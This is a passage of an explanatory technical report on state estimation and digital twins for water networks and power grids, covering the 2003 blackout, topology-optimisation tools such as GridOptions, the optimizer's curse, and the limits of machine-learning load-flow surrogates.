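The new estimate moves 80% of the way from the prediction to the reading, and its variance falls below that of either source:

$$50 + 0.8\,(46 - 50) = 46.8 \text{ m}, \qquad (1-0.8)\times 4 = 0.8$$

This is the basic step of the Kalman filter, a standard method of state estimation. For a whole network, the *Survey of Mathematical Models* lists the ensemble Kalman filter as a common choice. It runs many copies of the model with slightly different inputs, such as demands. The spread of the results gives the variance, and the way values at different places vary together, their covariance, is used to correct estimates where there are no sensors. If the head at a neighbouring junction without a sensor has a covariance of 3 with the head at the sensor, the weight there is 3/5, or 0.6. The same reading then lowers the neighbour's estimate by 2.4 m.

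The method depends on correct variances. Suppose the model correctly predicts a head of 50 m, but the sensor has drifted and reads 4 m too low. If the sensor's stated variance is still 1, the software gives the reading the same weight as before. The estimate becomes 46.8 m, and the calculated typical error shrinks to 0.9 m even though the estimate is now 3.2 m too low. The estimate for the neighbouring junction is now wrong as well.

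More readings from the same sensor make this worse. If each prediction starts from the previous estimate and nothing else changes, ten faulty readings bring the estimate to 46.1 m with a variance of only 0.1. Real estimators add some variance at every step to allow for changes in the network, so the variance does not shrink as much, but the estimate still settles near the false value. If the engineers had set the sensor's variance to 16, the first update would have moved the estimate only to 49.2 m. An attacker who falsifies readings can exploit the same weakness.

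A common check rejects readings that lie too far from the prediction. In this example, the gap should typically be about 2.2 m, the square root of 5. With a limit of three times that, the software would accept any reading within 6.7 m of the prediction, including the faulty one. By the next reading, the prediction has moved to 46.8 m and the gap has shrunk from 4 m to 0.8 m. To find faulty sensors, engineers therefore need to keep the gaps recorded before correction, or compare the readings with a model that has not been adjusted using the same sensor.

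### When the network changes and the model does not

A twin drifts when the real system changes but the model stays the same. For example, a crew closes a valve for a repair and forgets to reopen it, a contractor connects a new pipe, or a factory shuts and its demand disappears. The physics in the model may still be correct, but its valve settings, pipes or demands no longer match the real network.

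Engineers can detect a change in the real system by comparing the model's predictions with sensor measurements. When the model is well calibrated, the differences at each sensor scatter around zero. If a valve that the model treats as open is closed, water has to take a longer route, so the sensors beyond the valve read persistently lower than predicted, while those before it hardly change. This pattern helps engineers decide where to look for the cause.

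Small changes take longer to find. Suppose the gaps typically vary by 1 m and a closed valve lowers the pressure by 1 m. An alarm limit of 3 m would miss most of the individual readings. The average of 24 hourly gaps varies by only about 0.2 m if their errors are independent, so the change would stand out within a day. In practice, a hot day pushes many readings in the same direction, so engineers have to average over a longer period. With a tighter limit, they find changes sooner but get more false alarms. Even at 3 m, a utility with 100 sensors could expect six or seven false alarms a day if the gaps follow a normal distribution.

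Finding a gap does not identify its cause. Suppose that the 30 cm pipe described earlier loses 10.4 m of head instead of the predicted 6.4 m. Deposits may have reduced $C$ from 130 to 100. But a leak near the far end that raises the flow in the pipe from 100 to 130 litres per second would produce the same loss, because the formula depends only on the ratio $Q/C$. However precise the two pressure sensors are, their readings at that hour cannot distinguish deposits from a leak.

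Measurements taken at night can distinguish a leak from a rough pipe. If customers use only 20 litres per second at 3 a.m., the model predicts a head loss of 0.3 m. A rough pipe would lose about 0.5 m, but with the leak still running the loss would be about 1.8 m. A flow meter at the pipe's inlet would also show which is the cause. A partly closed valve is harder to tell from a rough pipe, because the losses it causes grow with flow in almost the same way, so a crew may have to check on site.

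Automatic recalibration can hide such a fault. If the software responds to the leak by lowering $C$ to 100, the gap and the alarm disappear while water continues to escape. Engineers can guard against this by monitoring the corrections as well as the gaps. Deposits roughen a pipe over years, so a 30-point drop in $C$ within a week probably has another cause.

### Water twins in use

Nashville's water utility is working with the technology company Xylem on a display that compares measured and modelled head across the network in real time. *From Data to Diagnosis* (2026), the description of a conference talk on the project, says the comparison gives engineers and operators insight into leaks, closed valves and undersized pipes. As the pipe example shows, these faults can produce similar gaps between measured and modelled head, so the display is most useful for deciding where to investigate.

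Singapore's national water agency, PUB, has a digital twin whose software recalibrates its hydraulic models every day. Bentley, the company that developed the twin with PUB, reports that the twin identified two leaks in its first three months and located each to within a kilometre. Crews can use that measured distance, but the count of two is harder to interpret without knowing how many leaks the twin missed, how many false alarms it raised and how soon crews would have found the same leaks by other means.

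In South Australia, the state utility used a live model during a drought to choose temporary filling points for properties without a mains connection. Autodesk, which sells the software, reports in *SA Water is advancing their digital maturity with live water network modelling* (2026) that the model helped staff find sites with enough pressure, safe access and little effect on pumps and storage. This is a plausible use of a hydraulic model, but the report does not compare these sites with the ones engineers would have chosen using an ordinary planning model.

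The error figures from Homaei and colleagues and from the sewer study are more precise, but they describe simulated networks, partly because researchers have limited access to calibrated models of real ones, as *Data-driven strategic sensor placement* points out. Utilities could provide more evidence from real networks by running field trials. For example, a crew could open hydrants at times and places unknown to the analysts and record how soon the twin detects the loss, how far its estimated location is from the open hydrant, and how many other alarms it raises in the meantime. *Digital Twin Applications in the Water Sector* found that only a few real-world projects had come very close to a full-scale twin, although it counts a system as one only if it can act on the network automatically.

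### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Grid operators also rely on state estimation, and the North American blackout of 14 August 2003 showed what can happen when it stops. An estimated 50 million people in the northeastern and midwestern United States and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start to the network of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) oversaw reliability in the wider region.

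A grid's state estimator combines measurements with a model of which lines are in service, and calculates the voltage at each connection point and the flow on each line. Contingency analysis, a second program, then checks whether the grid meets the N-1 rule. If the model includes a line that is actually out of service, the measured flows do not fit the model, and the estimator may fail to reach a valid solution.

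This happened at MISO at about 12:15. A 230-kilovolt line in Indiana was out of service, but the estimator did not yet receive the line's status automatically. To find the problem, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He corrected the status and obtained a good solution by 13:00, but forgot to switch the trigger back on before going to lunch.

Staff noticed at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again because the status of another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, was not linked either. That line had touched a tree at 14:02 and shut down. When an engineer suspected it at 15:09, an operator mistakenly told him that it was in service. The engineer kept trying to fit the measurements to the wrong network until about 15:29, when the operator called the neighbouring grid organisation to check. The tools were fully back in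 automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread. The Task Force found that losing Stuart–Atlanta had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid; it mattered only because its missing status disabled the estimator.

FirstEnergy's failure was harder to notice. Its alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The rest of the control system generally kept collecting valid measurements, but operators no longer received a warning when a line disconnected or a voltage went outside its limits. No separate alarm warned them that the software had stalled, so their screens looked much as they would in normal operation.

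At 14:41, the server running the alarm software failed, and the system transferred everything, including the stalled program, to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Some paper charts kept scrolling with their pens fixed at the last valid value, and the operators' screens sometimes took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of one to three. Technical staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but they did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working. An operator first told them about the alarms at 15:42.

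Meanwhile, three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines touched trees and shut down, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. After it failed, the grid no longer met the N-1 rule, but FirstEnergy did not run the analysis that would have shown this. Other companies telephoned with accurate information. When a neighbouring utility reported that a line had briefly disconnected at 14:27, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because nothing in his own system confirmed it. The operators had taken the lack of new alarms as evidence that all was well, and NERC, the industry body for grid reliability, partly blamed them for not noticing it in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004).

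The Task Force lists overgrown trees and FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own voltage limits as causes separate from the software failure. But working software would have given operators a current picture of the grid and about an hour, from the first line failure until the blackout spread, to reduce demand or call for help. They might not have managed it, since FirstEnergy also lacked an effective plan for disconnecting customers by hand in an emergency.

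### What changed after the blackout

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) states that FirstEnergy installed a fix for its alarm software in autumn 2003 and moved to a new control system in May 2004. Both FirstEnergy and MISO introduced procedures to stop technical staff from changing the effectiveness of monitoring tools without the operators' knowledge and consent. Operators had to train for emergencies for at least five days a year. The report also describes continuing work to make reliability standards mandatory.

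The Task Force initially recommended that authorities require annual independent testing and certification of control-room systems. NERC replied that this was neither necessary nor appropriate because its own audits would cover them. The Task Force agreed to drop the recommendation, provided the audits explicitly addressed these systems.

Later rules directly address outdated data and silent failures. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains that grid companies need criteria for judging the quality of live data and must show operators that quality, for example with colour codes. They must also show the quality of the analysis, including whether a state estimator has reached a solution and how far its results differ from measurements. A separate monitoring function must warn operators if the alarm software fails, and it must not fail at the same time.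 NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* places a similar duty on organisations such as MISO.

The underlying failures still occur. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* refers to a study of 521 control-system events that companies reported between October 2013 and April 2019. Because reporting was voluntary, the total cannot be used to tell whether such failures were becoming more or less common. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (June 2026) announced new guidance drawn from another SCADA failover event, the kind of transfer to a backup that failed at FirstEnergy.

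## How a simulation is turned into a recommendation

A simulation can calculate how a switching action would affect the grid. To recommend an action, software also has to generate the alternatives, compare their results and select the few that an operator has time to consider. GridOptions, the tool TenneT developed for planning the next day, shows how these stages work and what can be lost from one stage to the next.

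### The steps of GridOptions

GridOptions covers nine substations in one part of the 110-kilovolt network, and the only remedy it considers is changing the connections inside them. A plan specifies one arrangement of connections for each hour of the next day. Viebahn and colleagues list five quantities that the search tries to keep low:

- the heaviest line loading with all equipment working
- the heaviest loading after a single outage
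- the number of times the arrangement changes during the day
- the number of open busbar couplers
- the amount of switching needed to move from one arrangement to the next

The software starts from TenneT's operational grid model and a forecast of the power that will enter or leave the grid at each point. It first discards arrangements that would be unsuitable regardless of how power flows. At most three couplers may be open, each busbar in a split substation needs at least two lines or transformers, and no single outage may cut off part of the network.

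For each remaining arrangement and hour, the software calculates the simplified DC load flow, both with all equipment working and after each outage. A plan consists of one arrangement for each hour, so the number of possible plans multiplies with every hour. In the later TenneT study by Groeneveld and colleagues, each hour had roughly 20,000 to 39,000 possible arrangements, which gives about $10^{106}$ different plans for one day.

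A filter that the developers named Tetris selection then narrows the choice. It considers only arrangements that stay within the loading limits, and measures how many consecutive hours each one stays within them. It first picks the arrangement with the longest run. It then finds the hour that the selected arrangements cover least and picks the longest-lasting arrangement for that hour. It repeats these last two steps until every hour has enough options. Because the filter favours stable arrangements, it may discard one that would work best for a single hour.

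Next, the software joins the arrangements into plans. It builds a graph in which each point stands for one arrangement in one hour, and each step to the next hour has a score that combines the objectives. A shortest-path algorithm, the kind route planners use, finds the sequence with the lowest total score.

The recommendation depends on how much weight each objective gets. Suppose a day has three periods and starts with every coupler closed. If the couplers stay closed, the heaviest loadings are 80%, 98% and 78%. If one substation is split, the heaviest loading is 84% in each period. A plan's score is the sum of these loadings plus a penalty for each switch, and lower is better. With a penalty of 3 points, the lowest-scoring plan splits the substation for the middle period only, at 80 + 84 + 78 + 6 = 248. With a penalty of 7, the lowest-scoring plan splits it in the middle period and leaves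 it split for the rest of the day (255). With a penalty of 10, the lowest-scoring plan never switches (256).

GridOptions draws many sets of weights at random and keeps several of the best plans for each, so TenneT does not have to settle on one set. GridOptions also adds plans that keep the same arrangement all day.

This still produces too many plans to check or read. The software groups them by the substations they use, which usually gives four or five groups. It picks the best plan in each group on each objective, the best on average and a few with the fewest changes. It then runs the full AC load flow on the resulting 20 to 30 plans and shows the operator the results in the colour-coded table. The operator can then open the loadings for a particular hour and outage, or a diagram of the switches that would change.

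This process produced the simple plans that often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. A reduction of that size brings a line at 110% of its limit back to a safe level, but a line at 130% remains overloaded and still needs redispatch.

The benefit also depends on what operators would have done without the software. Viebahn and colleagues report a significant improvement over the plans operators often consider, but give no figure for it. Preuschoff, Fester and colleagues made this comparison with German planning data in *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* (2024). Their optimisation reduced its objective, a measure of the cost of relieving congestion, by up to 50.7% in theory. The switching actions that German planners had already chosen achieved about 70% of that reduction, with substantially less effort. Much of the benefit the software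 would show against a grid with no switching is therefore benefit that experienced staff already achieve.

### DC and AC load flow

Despite its name, the DC load flow describes an alternating-current grid. The name comes from the resemblance between its equations and those of a direct-current circuit. In an AC grid, the voltage at each point rises and falls in a wave, and power flows along a line when the wave at one end runs ahead of the wave at the other. For a line with negligible resistance, the power is:

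$$P = \frac{V_i V_j}{X}\,\sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

Here $V_i$ and $V_j$ are the voltages at the two ends as fractions of their normal value, $X$ is the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current), and $\theta_i - \theta_j$ is the angle by which one wave leads the other. The DC version assumes that every voltage is normal and every angle difference is small, so that the sine nearly equals the angle itself:

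$$P \approx \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{X}$$

Because the simplified equations are linear, the software can quickly calculate the effect of an outage from stored factors, without solving the whole network again. For example, if 40% of a failed line's power moves to a neighbouring line, and the failed line carried 50 megawatts, the neighbouring line gains 20 megawatts.

The simplification introduces errors. At an angle difference of 30 degrees, the DC formula gives a flow about 5% higher than the full one. The DC formula also ignores low voltage. If the voltage falls by 5%, a line needs about 5% more current to carry the same power, and higher current heats the line more. A line at 97% loading in the DC calculation may therefore actually be overloaded.

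Tests of a similar tool by Elia Group, which two European grid companies are evaluating, show how much this matters. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* reports that on one of the two grids, only 16.9% of the arrangements that the DC search proposed passed the AC check. About a quarter failed because the overloads had not improved or more lines were overloaded than before, although the DC calculation had shown an improvement. For many others, the AC calculation reached no solution. The developers suspect that voltage collapse was a major cause, but data errors or poor starting values can have the same effect.

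A German project had better results with a smaller, selected group of solutions. Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke (2026, *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization*) presented seven solutions from their DC-based optimiser to staff of the four German grid companies, and all seven passed the companies' AC checks. This shows that a DC search can produce sound proposals, but because the seven were selected, they can't be used to estimate how often such proposals fail.

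If the DC calculation wrongly shows an overload, the Tetris filter discards the arrangement and the operator never sees it. The AC check at the end cannot recover that arrangement, because it can only remove bad plans from those that are left. Viebahn and colleagues list AC calculations within the search itself as a possible improvement.

### Why TenneT deployed a fixed list

TenneT's first deployment used a fixed shortlist of plans instead of generating new ones every day, to save computing time and avoid giving operators unfamiliar plans. Most of the computing time went on the DC calculations for every arrangement and the AC calculations at the end. A faster computer alone would not have made daily new plans practical, because operators have to understand each new plan thoroughly before they can use it.

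The developers chose the shortlist by running the search offline on many historical days, so only the AC load flow and the table need updating each evening. The team reviews new candidates with the operators before revising the list.

A plan suited to an unusual day may therefore be missing from the list. How much this matters depends on whether the same arrangements work well repeatedly. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* found some evidence that they do. The researchers optimised the connections at two pairs of substations in a standard test grid for 365 combinations of wind and demand, and kept the four arrangements that came up most often for each pair. Choosing among these lowered generation costs over a full simulated year, though by at most 0.147%. A short list also lets engineers study each arrangement's short-circuit currents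 and dynamic behaviour in advance, which they could not do for thousands of candidates in an evening.

Elia's tool keeps the daily search and saves time elsewhere. Planners in Germany have about 45 minutes to choose switching actions, and those in Belgium aim for less than 30. The developers limited the software to 15 minutes so that people have time to review its proposals. Reading in the grid data takes seven of those minutes, the DC search three and the AC check five.

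### The Pareto front

With several objectives, there is usually no single best plan. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of plans that no other plan dominates. Suppose that a search produces these five:

| Plan | Heaviest loading after one outage | Changes during the day | Open couplers |
|---|---|---|---|
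| A | 112% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 97% | 1 | 2 |
| C | 88% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 99% | 2 | 2 |
| E | 80% | 5 | 3 |

Plan B dominates plan D because it has lower loading and fewer changes with the same number of open couplers, so nobody with these three goals has a reason to choose D. The other four plans form the Pareto front. Plan A violates the N-1 rule but stays on the front because it needs no switching, and an operator might combine it with redispatch. Whether C is worth two more changes than B is a matter of judgement.

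A search that adds up weighted objectives can miss parts of the front. Suppose one plan has a loading of 100% with no switches, a second has 92% with one switch, and a third has 80% with two. None dominates another, but the second plan beats the first only if each switch counts as less than 8 percentage points of loading, and beats the third only if each switch counts as more than 12. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the second plan never comes first. GridOptions reduces this problem by keeping several plans for each set of weights.

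### What an incomplete search missed

Developers usually cannot tell how much of the Pareto front their search has missed, because they do not know the whole front. Groeneveld and colleagues calculated the whole front exactly for one heavily congested day on part of the Dutch grid. With every coupler closed, the heaviest loading after an outage exceeded 100% for most of that day and peaked at 144%.

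The method treats consecutive hours with the same arrangement as one block. If the arrangement may change at most five times, 24 hours can be divided into blocks in only 44,552 ways. For each block, the program looks up the arrangement with the lowest peak loading, with a separate calculation for blocks in which all couplers stay closed. It can therefore cover every plan within the limits without constructing each one.

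The front contained 83 distinct trade-offs between loading, open couplers, number of changes and hours spent away from the normal arrangement. More than 163 million plans achieved one of these results, because different switching actions often score the same. The lowest loading was about 80%, with three open couplers and five changes. Some plans removed every overload with a single change.

The researchers then tested an evolutionary search on the same data. It starts with a set of plans, combines the hours of one plan with those of another, replaces some arrangements at random and keeps the better plans for the next round. They ran each of twelve settings 15 times, for about 30 minutes per run. The best setting found 9 of the 83 trade-offs, and no setting found a plan without overloads.

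The plans that the evolutionary search missed never used the normal arrangement with all couplers closed, and on this day no plan that used it could avoid overloads. Random changes seldom lead to such a plan, because each change tends to add another switching action, which worsens the plan's score. An operator who saw only the search's results could have concluded that switching was not enough and paid for redispatch.

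The comparison did not include GridOptions, which uses a different search, so it does not show how GridOptions would have performed. The study covers one day and treats the forecasts as certain. It also uses only the DC load flow, so some of the 83 trade-offs might fail an AC check. The exact method cannot handle the fifth GridOptions objective, the amount of switching between successive arrangements. An evolutionary search can include such objectives more easily, and its developers can test their results against the exact front, as can people who train machine-learning controllers for the same task.

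Searches that choose one action at a time can also miss solutions that require several actions together. For example, if two overloaded lines run in parallel, switching off one pushes more power onto the other, but switching off both can force the power onto other routes and solve the problem. Donkiewicz and colleagues examined 107 synthetic cases in which the best solution used two switching actions. In 28 of them, at least one of the two would have raised costs on its own. In 18, neither was the best single action. The Elia developers saw the same effect on a real grid, where no action worked alone but certain combinations reduced the total overload from 1,269 to 160 megawatts.

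### What a recommendation leaves out

Even a complete search covers only the options its designers included. GridOptions cannot propose switching off a line or changing a power station's output. Elia's tool splits a substation into at most two parts, but Donkiewicz and colleagues found a case where splitting one into three was the best solution. Designers leave out such options to save time or because operators have little experience with them, but the table of results does not list the omitted options.

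The same applies to outages. To save time, some programs check only the outages that were close to causing an overload before any switching. Donkiewicz and colleagues describe a case in which an outage that another method had left out became critical after the switching action, and only the final check of the complete list of outages revealed it.

A recommendation can also serve the wrong goal. Line loading is a convenient substitute for the cost of relieving congestion, but reducing it does not always reduce that cost. On real German data, one switching action moved congestion to a region where redispatch was cheaper, without removing it. Minimising overloads would have given no reason to choose that action.

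GridOptions' search leaves out several physical requirements. Splitting a substation changes the short-circuit current, which protection equipment has to detect and interrupt. Splitting can also affect whether generators stay synchronized after a disturbance. If the voltages on the two sides of an open coupler differ too much, operators may not be able to close it again safely. Viebahn and colleagues list voltage differences and dynamic stability as goals for later versions. The Elia developers leave the stability and short-circuit studies to the operators.

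Other constraints concern people and equipment. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen kinds of constraint on switching and finds that an optimiser can directly include only four: current and voltage limits in the company's own grid, the same limits in neighbouring grids, a connected network, and planned equipment outages. The other ten include staff availability, the order in which crews must operate the switches, and the procedure for restoring the grid after a blackout.

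Grid companies can add some of this knowledge to the software. Westerbeck and colleagues did so by asking operators why they would reject an arrangement, and the reasons included the need to coordinate with neighbouring grids. But rules written in advance cannot cover every circumstance, such as a crew being busy elsewhere that night. The German operators who reviewed the seven solutions considered all of them plausible at first sight but said some might not be worth the effort of coordinating with power station staff.

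Gardner and colleagues built an interface that lets an operator fix, edit or forbid an action and then rerun the optimisation. In their example on a test grid, the software found a twelve-hour plan that reduced its objective by 47.3% but needed 76 switching actions. From the sixth hour, the plan kept alternating between two arrangements. When the researchers fixed either one for the remaining hours, the objective rose by at most 0.5%. The software alternated for this small gain because its objective did not include the effort of switching.

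### The optimiser's curse

A wider search finds better plans according to the model, but it does not make the model more accurate. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026), a paper on planning in organisations, separates the two problems with a simple bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error the model makes about any available plan, and $\delta$ the difference, according to the model, between the chosen plan and the best one. Then:

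$$\text{loss compared with the truly best plan} \le 2\varepsilon + \delta$$

The factor of two arises because the model may underrate the best plan and overrate the chosen one. If the model's loadings are off by at most 5 percentage points and the search comes within 2 points of the model's optimum, the chosen plan can be up to 12 points worse than the best. A perfect search would reduce this only to 10. The bound depends on the largest error over all plans, including untried ones, and the average error in past tests is not enough to determine it.

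Searching also makes the model's errors more harmful, because it favours plans that the model overrates. Suppose that ten plans all actually cost 100, and that the model estimates each cost with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. Although each estimate is unbiased, the software picks the plan with the lowest one, which on average is about 92. That plan still costs 100, so the apparent saving of 8 does not exist.

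Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that decision-makers who take estimates at face value should expect disappointment even if the estimates are unbiased, because the selection itself creates the bias. The effect grows with the number of options the software compares. With 1,000 equal plans instead of ten, the cheapest would appear to cost about 84. In practice, similar plans tend to share errors, which makes the effect smaller than this calculation suggests.

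The optimizer's curse weakens when some options really are much better than others. For three equally good options, Smith and Winkler calculated an average disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. In a 2007 correction to their article, they put it at 0.54 if the true values lie one standard deviation apart and 0.21 if they lie two apart. They had originally published 0.22 and 0.05, so the disappointment shrinks much more slowly than they first thought as the differences between options grow.

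Unfamiliar options are especially risky. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for better wing designs, scores the designs with a surrogate model. The model's errors vary most for designs unlike those in its data, and the search moves towards such designs. An operator faces a similar problem when software recommends an arrangement that the grid company has never used. The plan may look excellent because it is good, or because the model is wrong in a way that nobody has had the chance to discover.

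### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates before anyone compares them. The adjustment moves each estimate towards the average for plans of its kind, and moves it further if the estimate is less reliable. If true costs vary around an average $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and the estimation error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the adjusted cost is:

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(\text{estimate} - m)$$

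The same kind of weighting combines a predicted pressure with a sensor reading. In the example of ten equal plans, $\tau$ is zero, so every adjusted cost is 100 and the false saving disappears.

The adjustment can also change which plan ranks first. Suppose similar plans cost 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The model estimates a familiar plan at 95 with a typical error of 2, and an unfamiliar one at 92 with a typical error of 8. The adjusted costs are about 95.7 and 97.8, so the familiar plan is now the better choice. To use this method, a grid company needs to know how large the model's errors are. It can compare past predictions with measurements only for plans it has used, so it knows least about the errors for new ones.

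Rechecking the chosen plan with a different model is simpler. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, its estimate for the selected plan in the example will average 100. But models often share errors. The AC check in GridOptions can correct errors caused by the DC simplification, but it uses the same forecast. If the forecast underestimates the output of the solar parks, both calculations may show a plan as safe when it is not. Suppose that, in the ten-plan example, each model's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 4 and a separate part with a standard deviation of 3. The second model would then put the selected plan at about 95 and seem to confirm most of the saving, even though there is none.

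Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found that this problem is widespread in research on data-driven decisions. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from such decisions, 53 measured the gains with a predictive model. They also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data designed so that no method could do better than random assignment. The usual evaluation still showed employment gains of around 60%. Finally, they proved that evaluating decisions with a separately trained model does not reliably solve the problem, even if that model is accurate on past data, because both models can be wrong in the same way about decisions that were rare in the past.

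Measurements are a more independent check. Viebahn and colleagues suggest evaluating plans afterwards with real-time data from the grid, because next-day forecasts usually contain errors. If the loadings of chosen plans regularly turn out higher than predicted, while those of other plans do not, the selection is probably favouring plans that look good because of prediction errors.

Planners can also prefer plans that perform well under many assumptions. Suppose plan A has a heaviest loading of 78%, 84% or 108%, depending on whether the solar parks produce little, the expected amount or a lot, while plan B has 90%, 93% or 97%. A search that uses only the expected forecast chooses A, but only B avoids an overload in all three cases. Testing plans this way protects against forecast errors if the planners have included the conditions that actually occur, but not against an error that is the same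 in every case, such as a wrong thermal limit for a line.

When two plans differ by less than the likely error, their ranking means little. On one of the grids that Elia's developers tested, the best arrangement reduced the total overload from 2,637 to 905 megawatts by disconnecting two lines or transformers and splitting two substations. Another reduced it to 918 megawatts without splitting any substation. The developers note that the 13-megawatt difference barely exceeds typical forecast errors, and they expect operators to choose the simpler arrangement.

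## Machine learning and language models inside the simulation loop

GridOptions calculates load flows with conventional equations, which takes too long for decisions close to real time. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, the developers of GridOptions propose speeding up these calculations with machine learning. A machine-learning program derives its rules from examples instead of from equations an engineer has written.

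Machine learning can do three jobs in such a tool. A surrogate model replaces the simulator, a trained agent chooses the action, and a language model operates the simulation programs in place of an engineer. A conventional solver can check some of the results afterwards, but how much depends on the job.

### Replacing the simulator

To build a surrogate model, engineers run the slow simulator many times with different inputs and adjust a neural network until its outputs match the simulator's. Zech and David describe a port structure whose detailed structural model was too slow for live use, so researchers trained a network on the model's results. The network now predicts the behaviour of the whole structure from sensor readings.

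*GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process for power grids. The software starts from a grid model, varies demand, generator costs and line properties, and takes lines out of service. A conventional solver then calculates the voltages for each case. For a standard test grid with 118 buses (connection points), 20 processor cores solve about 200,000 load flows in under 20 minutes. Optimal power flow, which also finds the cheapest generator outputs within the grid's limits, takes much longer. For a 10,000-bus grid, solving a similar number of cases takes about 3,600 core-hours, or roughly a week on 20 cores.

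Once trained, GENCO calculates load flows on large grids up to 30 times faster than Newton–Raphson, the standard iterative method for the full AC equations. It takes about twice as long as the DC calculation but also provides the voltages, which the DC calculation leaves out. For the optimal power flow, the speedup is up to 81-fold. Puech and colleagues warn that many published speed comparisons are unfair because the neural network runs on a powerful graphics processor and the conventional solver on a single processor core.

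Also, a faster calculation speeds up only part of a tool. Elia's software spends seven of its fifteen minutes reading grid data. If a surrogate made everything else 30 times faster, the software would still need more than seven minutes.

### Data, physics and graphs

A purely data-driven surrogate learns only to match the solver's outputs, so its voltages and flows may contradict each other. A physics-informed surrogate also learns from the equations. During training, the software minimises a sum of two terms:

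$$\text{loss} = \text{distance from the solver's answer} + \lambda \times \text{power imbalance}$$

The imbalance is the difference between the power entering and leaving each bus, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. GENCO also calculates the imbalance after each of several correction steps and uses it as an input to the next. This makes physically consistent answers more likely but does not guarantee them. Some other designs enforce the constraints exactly but require more computation.

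A graph-based surrogate represents buses as points and lines as connections, and passes information between neighbours. This lets it process grids of different sizes or with missing lines, whereas a plain neural network needs a fixed list of inputs. It is less good at capturing effects between distant buses, because information moves only one connection per layer. Designers can combine these approaches, as in GENCO, which is both graph-based and physics-informed.

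*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared several learned load-flow solvers on changed grids. Training on a mixture of grid layouts helped, and a graph-based design scored highest, at 94.9%, on a relaxed measure of physical feasibility. But the same training did not consistently improve results on the stricter, practical measure. The study concluded that existing solvers were not reliable enough to use directly in grid operation.

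The choice of inputs can matter as much as the model's design. In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested GENCO and two surrogates for optimal power flow, LUMINA and GridSFM. All three are foundation models, trained on many grids so that they can be adapted to new ones.

In one test, the researchers made a group of lines longer. LUMINA does not take a line's resistance or reactance as an input, so its answer stayed the same. On the 118-bus grid, its generator outputs were five times more accurate than those of the DC method at the original length, but 1.8 times less accurate once the lines were six times as long. GridSFM uses these inputs, and on a 2,000-bus grid it remained at least as accurate as the DC method at every length tested. But when the lines were eight times as long, a solver could complete an AC load flow from only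 70% of its answers.

### Why a low average error can mislead

Suppose a surrogate estimates the heaviest line loading in 1,000 test cases. Its estimates are off by half a percentage point in 980 ordinary cases and are 10 points too low in 20 heavily loaded ones. The average error is only about 0.7 points, but the large errors occur in the cases for which the operator needs the tool. A line loaded to 104% of its limit would appear to be at 94%.

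The physics makes this pattern likely. Consider a single line without resistance that supplies a town. Let $r$ be the town's demand as a fraction of the most power the line can deliver. If the town draws no reactive power (the part of AC power that moves back and forth without delivering energy), its voltage as a fraction of the voltage at the source is:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \sqrt{1 - r^2}}{2}}$$

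When demand rises from 50% to 60% of the maximum, the voltage falls from 96.6% to 94.9%. When it rises from 90% to 100%, the voltage falls from 85% to 71%. A surrogate trained only on the flatter part of this curve would predict 88% at the maximum if it extrapolated in a straight line.

Jolotia and Pareek found this failure in GENCO, even in a version its developers had fine-tuned (trained further) on the 118-bus test grid. The training data went up to about 1.25 times normal demand, while the grid's limit was at 2.45 to 3.43 times normal. The surrogate followed the true voltage within the training range, but its voltage error was 100 to 1,000 times larger at the limit.

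On the 2,000-bus grid, where the limit was only 1.31 times normal demand, LUMINA's error grew from less than half the DC method's error to 16 times that error. GridSFM, whose training data included higher demand, stayed more accurate than the DC method up to the limit. But it kept producing answers beyond the limit, where no valid solution exists.

A surrogate can also do well on one measure and badly on another, so a planner who checks only one can miss a problem. After the researchers added a short line to the 2,000-bus grid, GridSFM's error in generation cost stayed at 1.1%. But its settings required nearby generators to operate outside their reactive power limits, by up to 482% of their permitted range.

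Adding lines increased the fine-tuned GENCO's error by a factor of up to 20, compared with up to 5.5 for line outages, though the error remained below that of the DC method. Training data usually include outages but not new lines, so a grid with an added line is unlike those the surrogate was trained on. More data of the same kind did not solve the problem. With 250,000 solved cases, the error on grids with an added line was still more than ten times the error on the original grid.

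Resemblance to the training grids does not reliably predict accuracy either. LUMINA was 17 times less accurate than the DC method on one unfamiliar grid, even though the grid's size and four other measured properties were all within LUMINA's training range.

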